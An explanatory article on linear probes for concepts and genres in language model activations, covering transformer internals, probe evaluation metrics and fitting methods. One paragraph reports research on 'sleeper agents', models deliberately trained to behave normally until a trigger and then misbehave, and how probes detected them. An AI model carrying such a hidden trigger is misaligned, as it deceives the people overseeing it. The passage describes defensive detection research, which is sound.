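# Linear probes for concepts and genres in language model activations

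## What is a probe, and what does it read?

A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses the numbers a neural network computes while processing an input to score that input for some property. Researchers apply linear probes mostly to language models, the networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, to find out what information about a text is present inside the model, and where. The property may be narrow, such as whether a text mentions a bridge, or broad, such as whether it is a news report. To build a probe, a researcher collects texts with and without the property, runs the model on them, records the internal numbers and fits the classifier to those numbers. This process does not change the language model. Probes take little compute to train and are often accurate, and much of the literature on them concerns how far to trust that accuracy.

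### From text to activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design from 2017. A transformer works on tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary. Common words usually have their own token, while rarer ones are split into fragments with no meaning of their own. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". The sentence "The Golden Gate Bridge is closed." might become seven tokens, one for each word and one for the full stop. The model looks up a list of numbers for each token, called its embedding. At this stage, the list for "Bridge" is the same in every sentence.

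The seven lists then pass through a stack of layers, each made of an attention part and an MLP part. Attention moves information between tokens. It has several heads that work in parallel, and each head computes three short vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. The head takes the dot product of one token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, turns the results into weights that sum to one, and adds up the tokens' values using these weights. A head at "Bridge" can therefore bring in information from "Golden" and "Gate". Keller and Eisenmann give the example of "bat", whose vector may start out with features of both the animal and the sport and drop the animal ones if "baseball" appears earlier. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) treats each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix to get a much longer list, applies a nonlinear function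 to each entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the original length. The entries of the longer list are the MLP's neurons.

Neither part overwrites the token's vector. Each adds its output to it, so that after layer $\ell$ the vector is a running sum. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, write it as

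$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

where $h_0$ is the embedding and the other terms are the outputs of the attention and MLP parts so far. This running sum is the residual stream. After the last layer, a final matrix converts it into a score for every entry in the vocabulary, and those scores become the model's prediction of the next token. The formula leaves out some normalisation steps, which rescale a vector before it enters a part and in some models also after it leaves.

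An activation is the list of numbers that the model computes for one token at one of these points. The model's design fixes the list's length. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 2* (2024) lists 2,304 numbers and 26 layers for Gemma 2 2B, the smallest model in the family, and 3,584 numbers and 42 layers for the 9B model. For the seven tokens of the bridge sentence, the 2B model's residual stream has 182 activations, one per token per layer, or about 419,000 numbers. To compare models of different sizes, researchers often give a layer's depth as a percentage of the total, so layer 13 of the 2B model and layer 21 of the 9B model are both at 50%. A probe can also read the output of an attention part, a single head, an MLP or a single neuron, or the normalised vector that enters a part. The word "component" refers to this choice of input.

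Not every recent model keeps a single running sum per token. In its V4 series, DeepSeek (2026) widened the residual stream into several parallel vectors, which a small matrix mixes at each layer. Anyone who probes such a model has to specify whether the probe takes all the parallel vectors or only the combination that enters the next layer.

### A weighted sum

A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation $h$ by a weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant:

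$$\text{score} = w \cdot h + b$$

Suppose that activations had only three numbers, and that a probe for "mentions a bridge" had the weights $w = (2, -1, 0.5)$ and the constant $b = -1$. If the bridge sentence has the activation $h = (1.5, 0.5, 2)$, its score is

$$2 \times 1.5 \;-\; 1 \times 0.5 \;+\; 0.5 \times 2 \;-\; 1 = 2.5$$

A sentence about soup has the activation $(0.2, 1, 0.4)$, so its score is $0.4 - 1 + 0.2 - 1 = -1.4$. The cut-off is zero, so the probe classifies the first sentence as positive and the second as negative. The logistic function $1/(1+e^{-\text{score}})$ turns the two scores into probabilities of about 0.92 and 0.20.

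The weights $w$ define a direction in the space of activations. Moving an activation in this direction raises the score, while moving it at right angles leaves the score unchanged. Adding $(1, 2, 0)$ to the bridge sentence's activation leaves the score at 2.5, because $2 \times 1 - 1 \times 2 = 0$. A probe on Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 weights, so an activation can change in 2,303 independent directions without affecting the score. A probe is therefore narrow, because it reduces everything the model has computed about a token to one number.

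Finding good weights takes labelled data, and the steps are much the same for any property. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for more than 100 properties in seven Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They started with labelled text, such as GitHub source files labelled by programming language, or documents labelled by the collection they came from. They ran the models on these texts and stored the activations of the MLP neurons. When a property belongs to a whole text, researchers can average the activations over its tokens to get one vector per text. Gurnee and colleagues then fitted a classifier on part of the data, tested it on texts they had held back, and repeated this for every layer. They limited each probe to a small number of neurons, but the steps are the same for a probe that uses the whole activation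 vector.

It is essential to test a probe on texts held back from training, because a linear probe with 2,304 weights and a constant can in general separate any 2,305 texts without error, even if their labels are random.

The choice of negative examples matters just as much. Gurnee and colleagues discuss a probe for whether a name belongs to a politician. If the negatives are random tokens, few will refer to people, so the probe may learn to detect people in general. If the data contain only names of politicians and other people, no example separates "is a politician" from "is political", and the probe might respond just as strongly to "The Democratic Party" as to a politician's name.

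### Concept, topic, genre and register

Barez and colleagues define a concept as a unit of information that one can recognise across different contexts, including concepts that people have no words for. Fitting a probe requires labels, so a concept in probing is any property that a person can name and mark as present or absent in a text. Topic, genre and register are all concepts in this sense, though they are harder to label than whether a text mentions a bridge.

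A text's topic is what it is about, and its genre is the kind of text it is. *Automatic Detection of Text Genre* defines a genre as any widely recognised class of texts with a common communicative purpose, provided that the purpose is connected to some formal cues. Topic and genre can vary independently. *Controlling Out-of-Domain Gaps in LLMs for Genre Classification and Generated Text Detection* (2024) gives the example of a customer's comments on a jazz album, which are a review by genre and entertainment by topic; other reviews deal with science or history. Register is the style of wording that suits a situation. To describe the same breathlessness, a doctor may write "pt c/o SOB x3d" in a note, while the patient texts a friend "can't catch my breath since tuesday".

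*The GINCO Training Dataset for Web Genre Identification* (2022) notes that researchers use "genre", "register" and "text type" inconsistently and have no agreed definition of genre. One widely used collection, the Corpus of Online Registers of English, sorts nearly 50,000 web texts into eight "registers". The eight listed in *Explaining Classes through Word Attribution* (2021) include narrative, opinion, how-to and lyrical. These are genres in the sense above, so a classifier for them is a genre classifier, even if a paper calls it a register classifier.

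Some texts are hard to classify under any scheme. A recipe told as a story about a grandmother's kitchen has the purpose of instructions and the form of a narrative, so two careful annotators could label it differently. The GINCO paper mentions product promotions written as news articles. A news report about a software bug is easier to classify, since its genre is news and its topic is software. If it quotes three lines of Python, the concept "contains code" is present, but the genre is still news. *Mapping Mutable Genres in Structurally Complex Volumes* (2013) gives the travel guide as an example of a genre that depends on its subject.

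Papers disagree about whether vocabulary alone is enough to identify a genre. *ChatGPT: Beginning of an End of Manual Linguistic Data Annotation?* (2023) states that keywords are not enough and that a classifier has to find patterns of syntax and text structure. The 2013 paper on mutable genres reports that plain word counts identify many genres, provided the counts include what researchers usually leave out when they study a text's subject. This matters for probes because, if word counts are enough to recognise a genre, a probe that recognises it may have found little more than vocabulary.

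### Why a straight line

A linear probe separates positives from negatives with a flat boundary, which is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three. A small neural network can draw a curved boundary and sometimes scores higher. Many researchers still prefer the linear probe because its success is easier to interpret.

A text contains the information needed to identify its genre, so a strong enough classifier could work from the raw tokens. A powerful probe may therefore succeed by computing the genre itself rather than reading it from the activations. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) compares a photograph of a lion with the same image as raw file data. The raw data hold at least as much information, but a person could quickly recognize the lion only from the photograph. Similarly, information theory implies that a network layer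 cannot add information about the input, but the layer can rearrange that information so that a simple operation can extract it. A linear probe tests whether a linear operation is enough.

Experiments also support using linear probes. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave words random labels, so that a probe could succeed only by memorising them. They subtracted accuracy on this control task from accuracy on the real task and called the difference selectivity. Linear probes were more selective than MLP probes at part-of-speech tagging, with similar accuracy. Linear probes are also easier to fit because the usual training problem is convex, so the optimiser can't get stuck in a suboptimal local minimum.

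*Probing Classifiers*, a critical review by Belinkov (2021), reports the opposing argument, from Pimentel and colleagues, that one should use the most complex probe available because it gives the best estimate of how much information about a property the model holds. This is sound if the goal is to measure the total amount of information. But that total cannot increase from one layer to the next, so the best place to measure it would be the original text, and there would be little reason to examine the model's activations.

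The success of such simple classifiers fits the linear representation hypothesis, which states that a network represents a concept as a direction in its activation space. Under this hypothesis, the dot product of an activation with that direction measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding the direction to an activation pushes the model's output towards the concept. The strong form of the hypothesis covers every concept the network uses, while the weak form covers only some.

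In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) trace part of the hypothesis's appeal to a 2013 finding that, in word vectors, "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman". They also object that nobody can refute the weak form of the hypothesis, because its defenders can dismiss any counterexample as an exception. They argue that a testable claim has to name the model, the place in the model, the property and the data. Their survey also describes a small model trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62 to 75% accuracy. When the researchers relabelled the pieces as "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, accuracy rose to 99%. A linear probe may therefore fail only because the experimenter chose the wrong labels.

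### Where the method came from

Alain and Bengio introduced the linear classifier probe under that name in 2016, for networks that classify images. They compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a model, and made sure that the measurement did not affect the model. In ResNet-50, the error of their probes fell almost without interruption from 99% on the raw pixels to 31% at the last block.

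Probing is slightly older than its name, and Belinkov finds it in two 2015 papers, by Köhn and by Gupta and colleagues, who trained classifiers on word vectors to predict properties of grammar and meaning. Over the next few years it became a standard way to study what language networks had learned about parts of speech, tense or sentence structure. Researchers later probed for properties of what a text asserts, such as its truth. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory, credits Marks and Tegmark with a "truth direction" in 2023, a simple linear probe that distinguished true from false statements across a range of topics.

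Safety researchers then took up the method. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues tested it on "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt and then misbehave. As Barez and colleagues recount, the team wrote pairs of short exchanges in which the model answers yes or no when asked whether it is doing something dangerous. They averaged the activations for each answer and used the difference between the averages as the probe's direction. The pairs contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour, yet the probe picked out triggered prompts with an AUROC above 99%, which means that a random triggered prompt outscored a random normal one more than 99 times in 100. MacDiarmid and colleagues thought this was because the activations for triggered and normal prompts lay so far apart that many other directions would also have separated them.

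Researchers have probed for a much wider range of concepts since the grammar studies. Lee and colleagues list work on the latitude and longitude of places, political perspective, refusal, sycophancy and hallucination. In principle, a researcher can try a probe on any concept that has labelled examples.

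## What does an AUROC of 0.95 mean, and what does it hide?

Researchers judge a probe by how well its scores separate texts that have the property from texts that lack it. Accuracy, the share of texts the probe classifies correctly, depends on the cut-off, and a cut-off that suits one use may not suit another. Probing papers therefore often report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which takes every possible cut-off into account.

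### Building the curve

Suppose a probe for "mentions a bridge" scores seven texts. The three that mention a bridge (the positives) get 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the four that don't (the negatives) get 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. We start with a threshold above 0.9, so the probe flags nothing, and lower it past one score at a time. At each threshold, the true positive rate is the share of positives that the probe flags, and the false positive rate is the share of negatives that it flags.

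| Threshold just below | Newly flagged text | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | none | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | positive | 1/3 | 0 |
| 0.8 | negative | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 0.7 | positive | 2/3 | 1/4 |
| 0.4 | positive | 1 | 1/4 |
| 0.3 | negative | 1 | 1/2 |
| 0.2 | negative | 1 | 3/4 |
| 0.1 | negative | 1 | 1 |

The ROC curve plots the true positive rate (vertical) against the false positive rate (horizontal). It rises by a third for each positive and moves right by a quarter for each negative. Over the first quarter of the horizontal axis, the curve has a height of 1/3, so the area under it is 1/12. Over the other three quarters its height is 1, which adds 9/12. The AUROC is the total area, 10/12, or about 0.83.

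Counting pairs gives the same number. Three positives and four negatives make twelve pairs. The positive at 0.9 outscores all four negatives, and the positives at 0.7 and 0.4 each outscore three, so ten of the twelve pairs are in the right order. The two methods agree because each negative accounts for one quarter of the curve's width, and the curve's height there is the share of positives that outscore that negative, so the area is the average of those shares.

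If the second positive had scored 0.8 instead of 0.7, it would have tied with a negative. A tie counts as half a correct pair, so the AUROC would be 10.5/12, or 0.875. With $S^+$ for the score of a random positive and $S^-$ for that of a random negative, Gao, in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), gives the full definition:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(S^+ > S^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(S^+ = S^-)$$

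A tie appears as a diagonal step on the plot. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, note that some software instead draws the step to the right first and then up, which would give an AUROC of 10/12 here. Two programs can therefore compute different AUROCs for the same probe if its scores contain many ties.

A probe that gives every text the same score produces only ties, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5. Random scores also give 0.5 on average. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) trained probes to detect an error they had planted earlier in a chain of arithmetic. At the best layer, the AUROC was above 0.98 in all five models they tested. On the last token's embedding, before any layer had run, it was 0.500 in all five, presumably because every prompt ended in the same token.

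An AUROC below 0.5 means that the scores tend to rank negative examples above positive ones. Multiplying a probe's weights by −1 reverses the ranking of every pair, so an AUROC of 0.17 becomes 0.83. Goel and colleagues also tried to detect the planted errors from how unsure the model was about its next token. This gave an AUROC of 0.308 for one reasoning model, because the model was *less* unsure after an error. Reversing the signal would give 0.692, but doing so after seeing the test results is a form of cheating, since taking the better of two orientations lifts even random scores above 0.5 on average. If a trained probe falls well below 0.5 on new texts, either the property lines up with the opposite direction there or somebody has swapped the labels.

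### From a ranking to a decision

An AUROC of 0.95 means that a random positive outscores a random negative 95 times in 100. It does not mean the probe classifies 95% of texts correctly. Suppose the scores of positives and negatives follow two bell curves of equal width. An AUROC of 0.95 then puts their averages about 2.3 standard deviations apart. With equal numbers of positives and negatives, the best threshold classifies 88% of texts correctly. A threshold that flags 5% of negatives catches 75% of positives, and one that flags 1% of negatives catches only 50%.

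Real monitors can catch fewer positives than the bell curves predict for the same AUROC. Gao tested a monitor that combined activations with information visible outside the model to flag high-stakes requests. Its AUROC was 0.957, but it caught only 64% of positives at a threshold set in advance for 5% false alarms. A similar monitor for predicting refusals had a lower AUROC, 0.935, but caught 72%. The tasks differ, so these results don't show which monitor is better, but they do show that AUROC is a poor guide to performance at a single strict threshold.

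A paper can also report the true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports a low true positive rate at 1% false positives on all test sets but one. It suggests that false positive rates of 20 to 40% could be acceptable for its purpose, internal flagging in a system with more than one layer of monitoring. Partial AUROC measures the area under the curve only over the false positive rates that a user could accept. In the seven-text example, the full AUROC is 0.83, but the area up to a false positive rate of 1/4 is 1/12 out of a possible 3/12, or 0.33. Somebody has to choose the range, and when two curves cross, a small change in the range can change which probe scores higher.

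The false positive rate also depends on whether a case is one attempt at a task or several. Gao calculates that if a monitor has a 5% chance of a false alarm on each of ten independent attempts at a safe task, it will raise at least one alarm on 40% of safe tasks. One of Gao's monitors had an AUROC of 0.922 over single attempts. When each case consisted of ten attempts and the threshold was meant to limit false alarms to 5% of cases, it detected none of the 38 positive cases.

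### When positives are rare

Precision is the share of flagged texts that are positive. Recall is another name for the true positive rate. If positives make up a share $\pi$ of all texts, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \times \text{TPR}}{\pi \times \text{TPR} + (1-\pi) \times \text{FPR}}$$

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Take a probe that catches 90% of positives and flags 5% of negatives. If 500 texts in 1,000 are positive, it flags 450 positives and 25 negatives, and its precision is about 95%. If 100 texts in 10,000 are positive, it flags 90 positives and 495 negatives, and its precision is about 15%. The ROC curve is the same in both cases. For half of its flags to be right in the second case, the probe would have to flag no more than 0.9% of negatives while still catching 90% of positives.

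Hand, Christen and Ziyad (2024), in *Selecting a classification performance measure*, give an example from fraud detection. If one transaction in 1,000 is fraudulent, a classifier that is right about 99% of fraudulent transactions and 99% of legitimate ones will still be wrong about 91% of the transactions it flags.

Test sets for probes often have equal numbers of positives and negatives. *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026), a benchmark of ways to combine token activations into one vector per text, uses 300 of each for every concept. Few concepts are present in half of ordinary text, so a probe's precision can be far higher on a balanced test set than in use.

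The F1 score combines precision and recall at one threshold by taking their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the smaller of the two. For the probe above, F1 is 0.92 when half the texts are positive and 0.26 when 1% are. Random guessing also scores lower when positives are rare. In *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection*, Hermary, Mejri and Aouada (2026) found that random predictions had an F1 below 0.1 when 5% of cases were positive. An F1 of 0.26 may therefore be well above chance, and readers need to know the share of positives to interpret it. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for concept detection and steering, reports AUROC and also F1 on test sets with rare positives.

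### Scores as probabilities

The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving all seven scores in the bridge example leaves it at 0.83, but a user who flags everything above 0.5 would now flag nothing. A probe is calibrated if its scores match actual frequencies. For example, about 70% of the texts with scores near 0.7 should be positive. Expected calibration error measures the mismatch. It is the average gap between the mean score and the share of positives in bins of texts with similar scores, weighted by the number of texts in each bin.

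If we split the example's scores into two bins at 0.5, the lower bin holds 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. These average 0.25, and one of the four texts is positive, so the gap is zero. The upper bin's scores average 0.8, and two of its three texts are positive, so the gap is 0.13. Since that bin holds three of the seven texts, the calibration error is 0.06. Halving all the scores raises the error to 0.19.

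A probe can be well calibrated and still rank texts poorly. If it gives every text a score equal to the overall share of positives, its calibration error is zero but its AUROC is 0.5. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), a probe on a 4-billion-parameter model had a moderate AUROC of 0.81 but a calibration error of only 0.014, which fell to 0.010 after rescaling the scores. Such corrections are easy to make, but they may hold only for text like the text used to fit them; *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports thresholds that failed to transfer between registers.

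The table lists the question that each measure answers and its value for the seven texts.

| Measure | Question | Seven-text example |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | How often does a positive outscore a negative? | 0.83 |
| Precision | What share of flagged texts are positive? | 0.67 at threshold 0.5 |
| Recall | What share of positives does the probe flag? | 0.67 at threshold 0.5 |
| F1 | Are precision and recall both high at this threshold? | 0.67 at threshold 0.5 |
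| Area under precision-recall curve | How precise is the probe, on average, as it finds each positive? | 0.81 |
| True positive rate at fixed false positive rate | How many positives can the probe catch within a false-alarm budget? | 0.33 with no false positives |
| Partial AUROC | How good is the ranking within the acceptable range of false positive rates? | 0.33 up to a rate of 1/4 |
| Expected calibration error | Can a user treat scores as probabilities? | 0.06 with two bins |

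### Precision-recall area or AUROC?

The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall as the threshold falls. In the example, precision is 1 when the threshold reaches the first positive, 2/3 at the second and 3/4 at the third. Their average, 0.81, is the usual estimate of the area under the curve.

Many researchers prefer the area under the precision-recall curve to the AUROC when positives are rare. Saito and Rehmsmeier argue for the precision-recall plot by comparing two sets of 20 cases, one with ten positives and the other with five. In each set, a classifier correctly labels 60% of the positives and 60% of the negatives. Its point on the ROC plot is the same for both sets, but its precision drops from 0.6 to 0.33, so a reader who sees only the ROC plot may expect too much of the classifier. On a precision-recall plot, the chance level equals the share of positives, so it falls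 from 0.5 for balanced data to 0.09 when there are ten negatives for each positive.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute the general claim that precision-recall area is the better measure for imbalanced data. They found that claim in 424 papers, 167 of which cited nothing for it. Their argument starts from a pair of formulas in which $t$ runs over the scores of the positives:

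$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \mathbb{E}_t\left[\text{FPR}(t)\right]$$

$$\text{AUPRC} = 1 - \Pr(\text{negative}) \; \mathbb{E}_t\left[\frac{\text{FPR}(t)}{\Pr(\text{score} > t)}\right]$$

The formula for AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, differs from AUROC's only by a constant for the share of negatives and a division by the share of texts that score above the threshold $t$. That share is small at high thresholds, so false positives near the top of the ranking lower AUPRC much more than those further down.

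Suppose a probe ranks seven texts, from highest score to lowest, as negative, positive, positive, negative, positive, negative, negative. Swapping the first two texts corrects one of the 12 positive-negative pairs, as does swapping the fourth and fifth, so either swap raises the AUROC by 1/12. The area under the precision-recall curve rises by 0.17 with the first swap and 0.05 with the second. Whether the top of the ranking should get this extra weight depends on how the probe will be used. McDermott and colleagues recommend precision-recall area for search-like tasks, where someone acts only on the highest-scoring items and false positives do a lot of harm. They recommend AUROC when missed positives are the greater danger, or when nobody yet knows how the classifier will be used.

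They also prove that, when a property is much more common in one group than in another, precision-recall area favours improvements in the first group. In a simulation where 5% of cases were positive in one group and 1% in the other, selecting changes by this area sometimes worsened the ranking in the second group, while selecting by AUROC improved it in both. The effect was mild on real datasets, where the groups differed less. By the same logic, a researcher who uses precision-recall area to choose a probe for "contains code" may get one that works well on programming forums and poorly on news.

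The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Saito and Rehmsmeier focus on what readers infer from a plot, while McDermott and colleagues focus on which single number should be used to choose between models. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), on detecting early cancer in endoscopy, points out that neither the area under the ROC curve nor the area under the precision-recall curve shows how many false alarms a user will face. Precision-recall area also needs care when evaluating probes, because it partly reflects the share of positives in the test set, which the experimenter usually chooses.

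### Hand's objection

In *Measuring classifier performance*, Hand (2009) raised a more fundamental objection, that the AUROC weighs the two kinds of error differently for different probes. The best threshold depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. If a miss is four times as bad, for example, a calibrated probe should flag everything above 0.2. Averaging over thresholds therefore also means averaging over these ratios, and Hand showed that the AUROC weights each threshold by how many texts score near it. A calibrated probe whose scores cluster around 0.2 is judged mostly as if misses were four times as bad as false alarms, and one whose scores cluster around 0.8 as if false alarms were four times as bad as misses. But the relative severity of the errors depends on the task and should be the same for every probe. Hand likens comparing probes by AUROC to comparing two people's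 heights with rulers whose units depend on the person.

Hand's alternative, the H measure, uses the same distribution for the relative severity of false positives and false negatives for every classifier. Its original default treated both kinds of error alike. *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (Hand and Anagnostopoulos, 2012) proposed a default that gives more weight to errors on the rarer class.

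Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri replied in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance* (2011) that the chance of a positive outscoring a negative has the same meaning for every classifier. Hand's result also assumes that users always pick the best threshold for their costs. Flach and colleagues instead set the threshold at the score of a randomly chosen text and treated all cost ratios as equally likely. For balanced classes, the expected loss for every classifier is then $\tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \text{AUROC})$.

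That argument supports using the AUROC to measure ranking, as most probing studies do when they compare layers or methods. It is less helpful for choosing a probe for a known task, because it assumes that thresholds are set at random, and hardly anyone sets them that way. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012) therefore recommend choosing the measure based on how the user will set the threshold.

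### More than two genres

The AUROC measures how well a probe separates two classes, but a genre probe usually has to separate several. Ferri, Hernández-Orallo and Salido (2003), in *Volume Under the ROC Surface for Multi-class Problems*, write that the AUROC had not been directly extended to more than two classes because a precise definition is complex and elusive. The common workaround, called one-against-rest, is to compute an AUROC for each genre against all the others combined, then average the scores. Each genre's score therefore depends on the mix of other genres in the test set. News is easier to separate from source code than from opinion columns, so adding more code to the test set raises the score for news even though the probe hasn't changed.

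In 2001, Hand and Till proposed a version that avoids this by comparing genres in pairs. For news and opinion, it takes only the texts of those two genres and computes one AUROC from the news scores and another from the opinion scores. The average of the two is $A(i,j)$, and the overall measure for $c$ genres is the mean over all pairs:

$$M = \frac{2}{c(c-1)} \sum_{i<j} A(i,j)$$

Eight genres make 28 pairs. A pair's weight does not depend on how many texts are in each genre. A low AUROC for a pair means the probe confuses those two genres.

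When a probe assigns one genre to each text, researchers often report macro F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for all genres. In a collection of 90 news reports, eight sets of instructions and two song lyrics, a classifier that labels everything as news has an accuracy of 90%. Its F1 is 0.95 for news and zero for the other two genres, so its macro F1 is 0.32. Weighting the genres equally reveals the failure, but it also makes a third of the score depend on the two song lyrics. *Why2Speak* (2026), which uses probes to study when a model decides to intervene, takes macro F1 as its main measure because its classes are very unequal in size, and uses AUROC only to check how separable the classes are.

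### How certain is the number?

A different sample of test texts would give a different AUROC, and the bootstrap estimates how much it would vary. A researcher draws texts at random from the test set, putting each one back before the next draw, until the new sample is as large as the original. The researcher computes the AUROC on this sample, repeats the process a few thousand times, and takes the range that holds the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval. For an AUROC of 0.95, a standard formula gives an interval of roughly 0.91 to 0.99 with 50 positives and 50 negatives, and 0.93 to 0.97 with 300 of each. Hermary and colleagues warn that with very few positives, random predictions may reach an AUROC of about 0.75 by luck.

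The bootstrap assumes that the units it draws are independent. A test set with ten paraphrases of each of 100 texts has closer to 100 independent cases than 1,000, so drawing paraphrases individually can make the confidence interval about three times too narrow. The researcher should draw all the paraphrases of a text as a group. The researcher should also keep matched pairs together, where the negative is the positive text with the concept edited out. The two texts share a topic and a length, so their scores tend to rise and fall together. Drawing them separately ignores this correlation and usually makes the interval too wide.

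Researchers should also keep groups of similar texts together when they split data for training and testing. Otherwise, the probe may be tested on near-copies of its training texts. Goel and colleagues checked for this problem by holding out whole arithmetic problems, and the AUROC changed by at most 0.003.

The best way to compare two probes on the same texts is to compute the difference between their scores in each resample, because a hard sample lowers both. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* reports its probe's lead over a text-only classifier this way, as a difference of 0.035 with an interval of 0.032 to 0.039.

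If a probe ranks every test text correctly, its AUROC is 1 in every bootstrap resample, so the bootstrap interval runs from 1 to 1 however small the test set is. This is common: in *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026), logistic regression probes had an AUROC of exactly 1.0 in 67% of the experiments. Resampling the test texts also doesn't correct for the bias from reporting only the best of many layers.

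### Averages over concepts

If a paper reports a mean AUROC of 0.95 over ten concepts, the probe may have scored 0.95 on each, or 1.0 on nine and 0.5 on the tenth. In the second case it has learned nothing about one of the concepts, and a confidence interval around the mean would not reveal this.

Pooling different kinds of text into one AUROC can mislead in a similar way. Suppose forum posts score 0.9 with a concept and 0.7 without it, while news reports score 0.5 with it and 0.3 without it, and all four groups are the same size. The probe separates the texts perfectly within each genre, but the pooled AUROC is 0.75 because forum posts without the concept outscore news reports with it. *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* (2025) therefore splits the pairs into those within a group and those between groups.

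PoolBench shows how an average over concepts can hide large differences between them. Its best method had a mean AUROC of 0.78 over 17 concepts and three models. Six concepts, including academic tone, narrative and code documentation, scored above 0.90 with every method, while five, including causation, contrast and hedging, were near chance. Agarwal made the negatives for all five near-chance concepts by removing or replacing the telltale words in the positive passages, but took the negatives for the six easy concepts from unrelated sources, which may differ from the positives in many ways besides the concept. Some of the gap may therefore come from the test sets rather than from what the models represent.

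## How is a direction fitted, and does the method matter?

Every linear probe uses the same formula, $w \cdot h + b$, so two fitting methods can differ only in the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ they produce. The constant shifts every score by the same amount, which leaves the AUROC unchanged. If two probes use the same activations and one has a higher AUROC, the difference comes entirely from the direction $w$.

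### Difference-in-means and discriminant analysis

The simplest direction runs from the average activation of the negative examples, $\mu^-$, to the average of the positive ones, $\mu^+$:

$$w_{\text{DiM}} = \mu^+ - \mu^-$$

Difference-in-means subtracts one class's average activation from the other's to get the direction, $w = \mu^+ - \mu^-$, and has no settings to tune. To get yes-or-no answers, a researcher can put the cut-off halfway between the two classes' average scores, which gives $b = -\tfrac{1}{2}\, w \cdot (\mu^+ + \mu^-)$. The method ignores how activations vary within each class, so it is sure to find the best linear direction only if that variation is equally large in every direction.

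Linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which the statistician Ronald Fisher introduced in 1936, takes the shape of the clouds into account. It assumes that each class follows a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve extended to many dimensions), and that the two classes have different averages but the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$. This matrix lists the variance of each number in the activation and how strongly each pair of numbers varies together. Under these assumptions the log-odds that a text is positive are exactly linear in $h$, because the squared terms in the two Gaussian formulas are identical and cancel. The weights are

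$$w_{\text{LDA}} = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu^+ - \mu^-)$$

To estimate $\Sigma$, the researcher subtracts each class's average from the activations in that class and computes the covariance of the differences. If $\Sigma$ is the identity matrix, with variances of 1 and no correlations, multiplying by its inverse changes nothing. Difference-in-means is therefore discriminant analysis with the identity matrix in place of the covariance.

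The inverse covariance lowers the weight of noisy numbers. It also cancels noise that several numbers share, so a number that can't detect a concept on its own can still improve a probe. Suppose the class means differ by 1 in the first number and not at all in the second, and that within each class both numbers have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. Difference-in-means ignores the second number and gets an AUROC of 0.76. LDA weights the two numbers in the ratio 1 to −0.8, which removes much of the noise in the first number and raises the AUROC to 0.88.

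### Logistic regression

Logistic regression makes no assumption about the shape of the clouds, only that the log-odds are linear. It looks for the weights under which the correct labels are most probable. With $y_i = +1$ for positives and $-1$ for negatives, it minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2 + C \sum_i \log\left(1 + e^{-y_i (w \cdot h_i + b)}\right)$$

Each term of the sum is close to zero if the text's score is far on the correct side of the cut-off. If the score is on the wrong side, the term grows roughly in proportion to its distance from the cut-off. The first term of the objective is the L2 penalty, which discourages large weights and is stronger when $C$ is small. A penalty on the absolute values of the weights sets many of them to exactly zero, which is one way to fit a probe to a few neurons. There is no formula for the solution, so an optimiser improves the weights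 step by step.

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) proves that for Gaussian classes with a shared covariance, unlimited data and no penalty on the weights, logistic regression finds the same direction as LDA. A very strong penalty keeps the weights near zero, where every text has almost the same influence on them, so with equal numbers of positives and negatives the direction approaches difference-in-means. Changing the strength of the penalty therefore moves the probe between LDA and difference-in-means.

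Standardising the activations (dividing each number by its standard deviation) also matters, because it makes difference-in-means nearly the same as LDA that ignores all correlations.

### Directions found with few or no labels

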